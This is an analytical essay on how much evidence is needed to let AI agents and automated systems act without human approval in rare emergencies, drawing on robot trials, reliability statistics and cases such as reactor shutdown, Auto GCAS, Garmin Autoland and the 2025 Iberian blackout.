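Centauro is a research robot with two arms and four legs ending in wheels. *Flexible Disaster Response of Tomorrow* (Klamt, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes its final tests at KHG, the German nuclear emergency organisation. The operators sat in a separate room and hadn't trained for the tasks. A neutral referee rated each attempt. The team could try a task up to three times and counted only the best run.

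The robot received full marks on most tasks when people controlled it with help from some automatic functions. These tasks included connecting a fire hose and unlocking a door. It scored 75% on each of the two autonomous tasks. In the first, it drove around debris and began climbing a small staircase, but lost its balance. The planning software had the wrong centre of mass because nobody had updated its model of the robot after hardware changes such as adding the battery. In the second, the robot picked up an unfamiliar power drill with both hands, but one hand was slightly out of position and couldn't switch the drill on.

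These tasks differed from the ones people controlled, so the scores don't show what a person would have added. The staircase failure is more informative because it shows how a change to the robot, one of Murphy's five off-normal factors, can make an otherwise sound plan fail. Klamt and colleagues found that the more autonomous controls were generally faster for the difficulty of the task, but concluded that neither pure teleoperation nor pure autonomy was desirable.

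KHG's own robots had no autonomous functions in the exercise that Chiou and colleagues described three years later. This isn't clear evidence that KHG distrusted autonomy, because Centauro was a demonstrator without radiation protection and KHG couldn't simply have put it into service.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2015

DARPA had already tried to push teams towards autonomy in the finals of an earlier contest, the Robotics Challenge. Each robot had an hour for eight tasks, such as driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. For part of the course, the organisers limited the radio link to 9,600 bits per second, far too slow for live video. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* explains that a faster connection was available only in one-second bursts, up to 30 seconds apart.

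This stopped operators from steering continuously, but they still directed the robots. They typically waited for a burst, studied the images, told the robot where to go or where to put its hand, and waited for the next burst. Some robots could cut the hole by themselves once someone had shown them where. Ackerman and Guizzo, in *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, still saw too much teleoperation, which they attributed partly to the course being fairly easy. On the rubble, for example, operators chose the robot's individual footholds.

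*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, gives the teams' own explanations, drawn from voluntary self-reports and videos. No robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous. Usually a person located the object, and software often worked out its exact position and size. The robots planned their own walking, though operators could correct it, and none could have acted on a plain instruction to find and turn a particular numbered valve. Many teams had weak perception software and, according to Atkeson and colleagues, compensated by relying too heavily on the operator and the slow link.

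Operators were responsible for much of the success and many of the failures. On each of the top six teams, an operator made a major error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes operator training as perhaps the most important preparation for one of the most successful teams, whose robot completed seven of the eight tasks. Yet the team began regularly practicing near-complete runs only about two weeks before the finals.

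A lost link also caused a crash that simple autonomy could have prevented. The robot CHIMP apparently lost contact with its operators while driving and crashed the vehicle, although its team could easily have programmed it to stop if that happened.

Teams chose their level of autonomy for different reasons. MIT's team kept human input low on principle, even though more input might have been faster, according to Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session*. The second- and third-placed teams let operators take over when a robot ran into difficulty, according to The Robot Report. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) compared the teams' methods and found that a balance between the operator's abilities and the robot's was among the features associated with better performance.

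### Did people reject autonomy because it did worse?

In the Australian trial, autonomy did about as well as the operators in routine conditions and sometimes much worse in others. The operators had good reason to stay involved but no reason to drive the robots by hand, and they rarely did. Poor performance can therefore explain why people keep the ability to intervene, but not why they teleoperate a robot throughout, unless the software does much worse at a real site than it did in the trial.

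This seems at first to fit the prediction. The Australian operators had practised extensively on courses like those in the trial, and nobody would have blamed them for a death. Three of the four conditions were weak or absent, and the operators kept loose control of the robots.

The Robotics Challenge fits the prediction less well. Its operators had practised for months, several teams had built copies of the tasks, and no lives depended on the result, yet people still had to point out most objects. The simplest explanation for both cases is that people hand over the tasks that software does reliably. If so, people might let a reliable AI agent act alone in an emergency even if they had rarely drilled with it, which would count against the prediction. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because people find out what is reliable through drills and realistic tests.

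The results are also old. During the Australian trial, an operator said the software had improved significantly in the previous six to twelve months, so a robot's failure to explore beyond an obstacle in that trial is weak evidence of what robots can do in 2026.

### A course is easier than a disaster

The Australian robots looked for a fixed set of objects that their software could already recognize. Each object was worth one point, so finding a helmet counted as much as finding the mannequin that represented a survivor. The robots detected the mannequin within the first six minutes of all twelve missions, with or without an operator, so the operator hardly mattered on the measure closest to rescue. However, the mannequin may have been somewhere easy to find. Real victims may be buried or covered in dust, and a crew doesn't know how many there are.

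Having safety staff present also changed the task. One operator said he worried less about the robots because he knew other people were watching them. In a collapsed building, nobody can walk behind the robot, and a robot that falls over may stay there and block the next one.

DARPA also made its 2015 course easier than it had planned. According to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, only one of the eight tasks DARPA first proposed remained unchanged. The "surprise" tasks included pulling out a plug and moving it to another socket, and teams quickly built copies to practise on. Still, people often had to rescue the robots. Atkeson and colleagues judged that, among the teams that attempted every task, only two had robots that would have been useful, or perhaps even survived, without such help, and that none could have coped with Fukushima.

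Small differences caused trouble. The winning team had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and another team's robot fell after a four-centimetre error in its estimate of the ground's height. Some behaviours that had worked perfectly in the laboratory failed on a supposedly identical set-up at a DARPA test site.

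## What statistics and costs imply for systems that are rarely used

Even if the robots in the Australian trial had made no mistakes in their six missions without operator direction, that record would have been compatible with failure in more than a third of future missions. A few trials provide little evidence about rare failures, and real use adds few more when a system is kept for emergencies.

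### What a clean record proves

Say an AI agent fails in a proportion *p* of emergencies, and the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. Its chance of getting through *n* representative trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a system has been used *n* times without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above about 30. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a record of *n* uses without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

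An agency that drills nearly every week might run 46 drills in a year. If the AI agent passes all of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/46), or about 6.3%, so it could still fail in one emergency out of sixteen. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 drills without a failure, or 473 with one failure. At one drill a month, 299 drills take 25 years. At the pace of the documented robot deployments between 2001 and 2013, they would take about 114 years.

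An agent with 46 clean drills may have a failure rate far below 6.3%, since that figure is a bound and not an estimate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same problem in terms of odds. An observer with no prior opinion who sees a program run for some period without failing should give it even odds of running that long again without failing. Their main example was aircraft equipment with a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The observer would have to watch the equipment run for a billion hours without failing before giving it even odds of doing so again.

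Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the clean-record formula to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A rarely used system may not need targets nearly that severe. An agent that acts once a year and fails in 1% of its uses would fail about once a century. Butler and Finelli (1993) are known for the pessimistic conclusion of *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, but they allowed an exception for such systems. In their example, the required failure probability is one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, and each test lasts a tenth of a second. A program that receives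 ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a month would need 16 days. They added that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that someone must also check whether each answer was right.

So the difficulty in testing a rarely used agent is getting enough realistic emergencies to test it on, not the rare use itself.

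Testers also have to distinguish between kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. If the log doesn't show which of these failures occurred, even an assessor who is trying to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. An agent with authority to disconnect a district can make the same two mistakes, so a drill log should record them separately.

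### Many simulator runs, few scenarios

Simulated emergencies could help make up for the shortage of real ones. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster, cheaper computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The remaining doubts are about other things, such as whether the test set-up and the procedure for marking answers right or wrong can be trusted.

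Another problem is that simulator runs often share scenarios. If an agent copes with a particular storm once, it will probably cope again when the testers rerun the storm with slightly different timings, so the second run adds little. Suppose there are *m* runs of each scenario, and the outcomes of any two runs of the same scenario have a correlation ρ. The variance of the average outcome is then 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs, because each run varies partly in step with its *m* − 1 companions. Dividing by this factor gives the effective number of runs:

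effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Suppose a system is tested in 20 scenarios with 50 runs each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario (ρ) is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 39 independent ones. If none of the runs failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly 7.4%, not the 0.3% calculated by treating all 1,000 as independent.

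More computing time hardly helps. With the same 20 scenarios and the same correlation, the effective number of independent runs can never exceed 40, even after a million actual runs. Running 299 different scenarios once each would provide far better evidence, but someone has to write 299 scenarios that differ in ways that matter. The same limitation applies to any simulation of a grid failure or a nuclear confrontation that replays a few scripted situations.

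The formula is exact for the variance of an average but only a rule of thumb for a clean record. Testers also can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because it contains no failures to compare. They have to assume a value, and the most cautious one, ρ = 1, reduces the thousand runs to 20.

### Tests with the wrong mix of situations

Everything so far assumes representative trials. Subtracting the overlap of the test shares *p*ᵢ and the real shares *q*ᵢ, Σ min(*p*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ), from 1 gives the total variation distance between the two mixes, which is also half the sum of the differences in shares:

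*d* = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|.

The failure rate in the emergency can exceed the tested rate by at most *d*. Let *f*ᵢ be the agent's failure rate in situations of kind *i*, and assume it is the same in a test as in the real event. The tested rate is then Σ *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ and the emergency rate is Σ *q*ᵢ*f*ᵢ. The gap is widest, and equals *d*, if the agent always fails in the kinds of situation that are more common in the emergency than in the test and never fails in the others.

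Here is an invented example for an agent that handles blackouts.

| Kind of situation | Share of tests | Share of real blackouts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fault, good data | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Storm damage in many places | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Faults with false sensor readings | 0% | 20% | 20 points |

Half of 30 + 10 + 20 is 30, so *d* is 0.3. If 299 tests without a failure put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in testing, the failure rate in real blackouts could still be as high as 31%.

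A closer calculation gives a somewhat lower limit. Storms make up 30% of the tests, so an agent that fails in fewer than 1% of tests can fail in at most about 3.3% of storms, which adds 1.3 points to its failure rate in real blackouts. Nobody has tested it with false sensor readings, so it could fail every time it receives them, which adds another 20 points. The limit is therefore about 21.3%, nearly all of it from situations missing from the tests. Another 299 tests with the old mix would barely lower it, but 46 tests with false readings and no failures would cut the 20 points to about 1.3.

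For pandemics and nuclear confrontations, *d* itself is unknown, because the real shares are uncertain and some kinds of situation will be missing from every table.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) likewise treats driving conditions as a mix of scenarios in certain proportions. In its example, a car has driven through the winter without failure and will now drive in the same city in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without failure count for only as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. The change from ordinary days to emergencies is less favourable than this one, because difficult scenarios become more common.

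### Evidence from before the trials

The count of 299 trials is for an agent about which nothing is known in advance. Engineers usually know something about the agent, and they can use that knowledge to reduce the number of trials through a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and which few people could honestly defend. In the conservative version, the assessor commits only to a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than some target. The method then considers every distribution that fits this belief and reports the least favourable answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method, which already had uses in fields such as nuclear safety, to self-driving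 cars and compared the results with Kalra and Paddock's figures. For a clean record, their confidence that the failure rate is below *p* is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ],

where θ is the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε. The least favourable distribution puts all the belief at two points. Either the system only just meets its target ε, or it only just misses the claimed limit *p*.

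For the emergency agent, let the claim be a failure rate below 1%, and let the engineering target be ten times stricter, at 0.1%. The number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence then depends heavily on θ:

- 83 trials if the assessor was already 90% confident that the agent met the target;
- 326 trials if the assessor was 50% confident;
- 569 trials if the assessor was 10% confident.

Bayesian 95% confidence is a degree of belief, whereas in the earlier formula it describes how often a worse system would pass. The counts can still be compared as standards for a decision. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars, where a strong prior cut the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million and a weak one raised it to 476 million.

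Prior evidence can reduce the number of trials, but the 90% then needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing on simulations, the record of similar systems, and separate safety mechanisms simple enough for engineers to verify. Such mechanisms are promising for AI agents because, although nobody can verify a large model line by line, engineers might verify a small program that blocks any command to disconnect a hospital. That would give confidence about one kind of disaster, but not about the agent's judgement in general.

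Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of arguments based on similar systems because software engineers had no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. They also calculated that if a system must typically last a million hours and testers can run it for only a thousand, the testers must almost believe it will last a million hours before they start.

### The cost of each use

Gathering evidence costs money, and a system used only in disasters has few uses over which to spread that cost. If a system has a fixed cost *F* and people use it *N* times during its life, the fixed cost per use is *F*/*N*. The following figures are illustrative and assume a ten-year life.

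| | Disaster-only system | System in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in ten years | 30 | 3,650 |
| Building and basic assurance, $20 million | $667,000 per use | $5,480 per use |
| Extra evidence needed to act without approval, $5 million | $167,000 per use | $1,370 per use |
| Paying a person to approve actions | $2,000 per use | $2,000 per use |

The bottom two rows bear on human control. In daily use, the extra evidence costs less than the approver, so an organisation could save money by letting the agent act alone. In the disaster-only system, the evidence costs more than eighty times as much as the approver, so an organisation could keep a person in charge purely to save money, even if it did not distrust the agent.

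However, staff time is rarely what matters most in an emergency. If waiting for approval adds more than about $165,000 of damage each time, as it might well in a large blackout, the extra evidence is worth buying even if the system is used only 30 times. The cost argument therefore predicts close human control mainly where speed adds little. It also depends on who pays, because the agency has to find the $5 million while most of the damage falls on other people.

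Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system. Unlike a robot, an AI agent can be copied for little more than the cost of computing time, so the main expense of testing one is likely to be writing realistic scenarios and judging the results.

### What everyday use of a general model can change

General-purpose AI could relax the volume condition. Its developer spreads the cost of building the model over all its users, so an emergency agency wouldn't have to pay the $20 million in the table alone. The agency would still have to pay the $5 million for emergency evidence, which ordinary customers have no reason to share. Using the model for daily work also makes staff familiar with it and produces a long record. In the prediction, daily use counts as volume only if the daily task is close to the emergency one, as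 when a grid operator's agent reroutes power around routine maintenance.

Frequent use also allows confidence in a system to grow gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this can work for a new type of aircraft. Test flights can't establish that the type will be safe for its whole life, but they may justify six months of service with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they support another six months with a larger fleet. By 2014, the Airbus A320 series had completed more than 62 million flights. An agent used only in pandemics has no comparable period of regular, small-scale use in which to gather evidence.

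Everyday use alone can't make the tests representative. Suppose an agent works for 10,000 ordinary days without failing, which puts its everyday failure rate below about 0.03%. If 20% of the situations in a real blackout never occur on an ordinary day, the agent could still fail in all of that 20%, even after ten million ordinary days without a failure.

Conservative Bayesian inference gives a harsher version of this result. Zhao and colleagues consider a system that moves to a new setting, when the assessor's only belief about that setting is some degree of confidence that it is no more dangerous than the old one. If the assessor is 90% confident that the system met its target in the old setting and 99% confident that the new one is no more dangerous, then after 69 million clean miles in the old setting, the system still needs about 19 million in the new one. If the second figure is 80%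 instead of 99%, it needs about 170 million. If it is 10% or less, the worst-case confidence in the new setting is zero no matter how long the old record is, and hardly anyone would be even 10% confident that a pandemic is no harder than a normal week.

An agency could make the agent's experience a closer match to emergencies by collecting situations that everyday use rarely produces and running the agent through them. Everyday use would supply a few, such as a sensor failure. The rest would have to come from past disasters, deliberately introduced faults and scenarios that people invent. The agency would have to do this extra work whether the model was general or purpose-built.

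### The same arithmetic for human decision-makers

These limits apply equally to people. If an official has managed five serious blackouts without a major mistake, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 45% on their rate of major mistakes. Most heads of government have never managed a nuclear confrontation, so they have no record to put into the formula.

Kalra and Paddock had a reliable benchmark for human drivers only because Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013. No such benchmark exists for ordering quarantines or shedding load in a collapsing grid. Suppose officials make a serious error in 10% of emergencies and an agent makes one in 5%. A study would need about 435 comparable emergencies handled by officials and another 435 handled by the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance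 level. If a type of emergency happens once a decade, there will never be enough cases on record to show the difference.

A lack of proof that the agent is safe therefore does not prove that the person is safer. If an organisation requires a demonstrated failure rate for the agent but not for the person, people will keep control by default. The prediction could then come true, but it would still be unclear whether close human control does less harm.

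The agent may even get more testing than a human crew. KHG's trainees averaged 65 minutes per run in their nuclear exercise, and at that pace a crew would need about 324 hours to complete 299 runs. Many copies of an agent could do the equivalent in parallel, without fatigue.

One advantage of relying on people is that two officials with different careers will probably make somewhat different mistakes, while copies of one model may all make the same one. If every hospital in a country relied on the same model, a single weakness could appear in all of them on the same day. In the simulator formula, ρ would be close to 1 across the country, so a thousand hospitals would provide little more evidence than one.

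An approver catches fewer of an agent's errors when the same cases are hard for both. If an agent proposes a wrong action in 5% of cases and the approver overlooks a fifth of these, 1% of actions will be wrong. This assumes that the approver spots errors as well in hard cases as in easy ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, in the hope that the programs would fail on different inputs. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, an approver who reads the same false sensor data as the agent may make the same mistake. If the approver overlooks four-fifths of the agent's errors in such cases, 4% of actions will be wrong, compared with 5% without an approver.

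## Emergency systems that already act without waiting for a person

Some machines already take drastic action in rare emergencies without waiting for a person's approval. Nuclear reactors shut themselves down, fighter aircraft pull themselves out of dives, and power grids cut off whole districts. Most of these are automatic protection systems and none is an AI agent, so they can't directly refute the prediction. They do show that people don't always insist on control when an emergency is rare and the stakes are high.

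### Reactor shutdown

A reactor's protection system measures quantities such as coolant pressure and the number of neutrons in the core. In a typical arrangement, four separate channels measure each quantity, and the system shuts down the reactor if at least two of the readings pass a set limit. In many designs, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The shutdown signal cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. A power failure also cuts the current, so it shuts down the reactor too.

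The two-out-of-four rule guards against both of the mistakes a protection system can make. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and that the channels fail independently. The system misses the danger only if at least three channels miss it:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004,

or about four times in a million. A false shutdown needs at least two false alarms, which happens about six times in 10,000. Faults that affect several parts at once make the real figures worse. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, two circuit breakers that should each have cut the current both stuck, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later.

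Designers must also show that the plant would stay safe for some time after an accident began even if the operators did nothing. In European designs this period is commonly 30 minutes. Operators may act sooner, but designers can't assume they will, because people facing dozens of alarms need time to work out what has happened. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut itself down within seconds and the emergency cooling pumps started automatically. The operators misread the state of the plant and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

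Shutting down a reactor doesn't end the emergency, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. At Fukushima Daiichi, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling. The meltdowns followed over several days, while people were in charge. Crews steered their robots by hand during this later phase.

### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

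The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it with Lockheed Martin. The software uses GPS and a digital map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the terrain, and starts a recovery at the last instant.

The delay before Auto-GCAS acts is deliberate. Air Combat Command lists as one of its design rules that the system should activate only when needed to avoid a collision. Pulling up earlier would leave more margin but would also interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose. By the time the system acts, any pilot who was able to respond has already had the chance. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a case in which the pilot had passed out, so asking for approval would have been useless.

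Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and claims that it can prevent 98% of these crashes. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, perhaps because one count is older. Confirming the 98% would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. Counting saves is also partly a matter of judgement, because someone has to conclude that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easy if the pilot was unconscious but harder if he was only distracted.

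Auto GCAS rarely acts, but it runs on every flight. Each uneventful flight tests whether it interferes with the pilot unnecessarily, so evidence about false activations accumulates quickly, much faster than evidence about missed collisions.

Acceptance still took decades. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR dates the technology to the mid-1980s, nearly 30 years before the Air Force began installing it on much of its fighter fleet. Data storage was inadequate at first, and the prospect of saving money by losing fewer aircraft eventually convinced the Pentagon.

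### An emergency landing with two conscious pilots

Garmin's Autoland takes over a small aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It then picks an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway. It won a major aviation award in 2020, but Garmin confirmed its first use in a real emergency only after a flight in December 2025, according to King Air Magazine.

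McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* reports that a Super King Air 200 suddenly lost cabin pressure on 20 December after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The aircraft's Autoland system activated automatically. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that both pilots were conscious and, after some initial confusion, chose to monitor the system because flying conditions were complex. They could have switched it off. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

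The system's automated radio calls reported "pilot incapacitation", but the company operating the aircraft later said that neither pilot was incapacitated, according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*. The pressure had dropped, but the conclusion about the pilots was wrong. The error did no harm this time, though it misinformed controllers about the pilots' condition.

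Regulators had certified Autoland years before it faced a real emergency. A single success is weak evidence of reliability, because by the clean-record formula the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after one use is 95%. The evidence had to come from testing. Although emergency landings are rare, they consist mostly of ordinary manoeuvres, such as descending, following an approach and braking on a runway, which engineers can test as often as they like on healthy aircraft with a pilot on board.

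Autoland fits the prediction poorly. It had almost no real use, and the passengers it is meant to rescue have typically never practised with it, yet regulators let it fly all the way to the ground. Of the four conditions, only the lack of representative tests clearly didn't apply, because such tests were available for Autoland. This suggests that lacking them may matter more than low volume.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

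Automatic protection failed in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, when the grid collapsed at 12:33. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing on that report, *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first ever caused by overvoltage.

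Grid operators have to control frequency and voltage. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid and falls when demand exceeds generation. In Europe it is 50 hertz. Voltage varies from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields without doing net work. Too much reactive power raises the voltage, so a grid needs equipment that can absorb it.

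Spain had too little of this equipment responding quickly enough. According to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026), only ten conventional power stations were adjusting to changes in voltage, and few of them were near the wind and solar plants concentrated in the south-west. Spanish rules had most of the renewable plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. If a plant's output fell by 10%, the reactive power it absorbed also fell by 10%.

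In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid twice began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations with measures that included reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these also raised the voltage. The operators had minutes to act and, as UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out, were following predefined procedures, but their actions still helped create the conditions for the collapse.

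Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* give the sequence from there:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising from below 420 kilovolts (kV). Over the next minute, large renewable plants cut output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and smaller ones lose 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
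| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, losing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, losing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:20–21 | The lines to Morocco and the alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

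Automatic protection drove much of this cascade. When the voltage at a plant's connection got too high, a relay disconnected the plant to protect its equipment. This was safe for the plant but dangerous for the grid, because the plant stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose elsewhere on the grid and more plants disconnected. Some relays were also set to trip below the legal voltage limits. The Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kV, well below Spain's limit of 435 kV.

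In Spain, the voltage was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds, according to the extract from the panel's report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). That was too short to count as a voltage violation under the European rules for classifying incidents, which require more than 30 seconds.

### Why cutting demand didn't help

Automatic load shedding disconnects pumps and then blocks of customers when the grid frequency falls too low. This reduces demand, giving the remaining generators a chance to keep up. The panel found that the schemes in both countries activated as designed and met the applicable requirements. The trigger was also correct, because the frequency really was falling after so many plants had disconnected.

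The trouble is what load shedding does to voltage. A transmission line both supplies and absorbs reactive power, and the net amount it supplies is roughly

*BV*² − *XI*²,

where *V* is the voltage, *I* is the current, and *B* and *X* are fixed properties of the line. Disconnecting customers reduces the current. If the current halves, the second term falls to a quarter of its former size, and the line has more reactive power left over to push the voltage up. The low frequency called for less load, while the high voltage called for more.

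Bialek concludes that load shedding tended to increase the voltage for this reason. The Spanish government's investigation said only that load shedding may have contributed, according to Modern Power Systems. The size of the effect is hard to establish. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said that load shedding on its own network had worked correctly but that it lacked the information to assess what had happened on the local distribution networks.

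The same kind of scheme saved the Spanish grid on 24 July 2021, when the only serious problem was a shortage of power, which the scheme is designed to correct. Spain was importing 2,500 MW from France when the connection failed. The frequency in the cut-off area fell to 48.65 hertz, and automatic load shedding disconnected 1,995 MW of pumps and about 3,068 MW of other load (ENTSO-E, *Outage of French-Spanish interconnection on 24 July 2021*, 2021). Operators reconnected the grid to France after 33 minutes and then restored supply to the customers who had lost it (ENTSO-E, *A short outage of French-Spanish interconnection on 24 July 2021*, 2021).

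Load shedding can fail even when the problem is a shortage of generation. In July 2025, part of the Czech grid became isolated with far more demand than generation. Load shedding couldn't stop the frequency from falling, and the area collapsed immediately, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026).

The Iberian collapse is an example of a situation the tests did not cover. The engineers had planned mainly for generation shortages, and no European grid had collapsed through a cascade of overvoltage disconnections before.

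Operators couldn't have filled the gap either. Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but operators had to switch them by hand. When the voltage began to rise, only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, partly because operators had disconnected some reactors during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. They had no time to connect the rest. The panel now recommends switching the reactors automatically.

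People disagree about the underlying cause. *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026), commissioned by the power companies Endesa and Iberdrola, attributes the blackout to a lack of conventional generators able to control voltage in the south and centre. ENTSO-E's panel found no single cause and says that some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than required. Either way, people could have prevented the blackout only before the cascade began.

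### Hours of restoration

heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the rest of Europe hardly noticed the collapse because the automatic separation worked promptly and safely. The collapse came 84 seconds after the first rise in voltage, but Portugal's transmission grid was not fully restored until 00:22 the next day, and Spain's until about 04:00, about fifteen and a half hours after the collapse.

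People directed this work. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators first used a few that can start without it, a procedure called a black start. They gradually connected customers to each of these stations, matching demand to generation, and then joined the separate networks. They also imported power from France and Morocco. Two black starts succeeded in Portugal, according to Lusa (2025). In Spain, attempts failed in six areas, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore power there from neighbouring areas.

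Telephones failed at distribution companies and power stations, some black-start units were hard to start, and solar plants that nobody could control made the small islands unstable. No single measurement would have revealed these problems. Someone had to decide whether to try a failed island again or wait for a neighbour. A wrong decision could waste hours, but they usually had a chance to correct it.

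Restoration teams rarely practice together. The panel recommends joint training at least every three years for grid operators, distribution companies and major users. At that pace, it would take about 900 years to complete the 299 failure-free drills needed to bring the upper bound on a failure rate below 1%.

### Fast and slow phases

Close human control is possible only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time before the damage is done.

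The Iberian operators had 27 seconds between the disconnection at Granada and the collapse, and about five of those seconds remained when load shedding began. Nobody could have approved disconnecting each block of customers in that time, so the grid companies had to choose between automatic action and none. People made the decisions during the restoration, when there was time.

Fukushima had the same two phases, with an automatic shutdown followed by days of human decisions. The European grid split of 8 January 2021 did too, although people began acting sooner. Automatic and manual measures started immediately after the split, and operators rejoined the two parts within about an hour, according to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021*.

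So people sometimes give up control because they can't keep it, whatever they think of machines. The four conditions matter only when people have time to choose, and in a pandemic they nearly always do. Because a health minister has hours or days to consider a quarantine, automatic load shedding is no reason to expect her to let an agent order one.

People accept some of these systems for reasons other than speed. Autoland takes minutes to fly to an airport and land, but people accepted it because there might be no pilot able to do so. In Colorado, two able pilots then left it on. An emergency agency that has lost most of its staff could be in a similar position, with plenty of time to decide but nobody qualified to do so.

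AI agents may not suit the fast phase. An agent that reads reports, makes a plan and calls several tools could easily use up five seconds before acting, whereas a relay responds in a fraction of a second. Agents are more useful in the slow phase, including as advisers to grid operators, where people can still require approval for each action.

### What the accepted systems have in common

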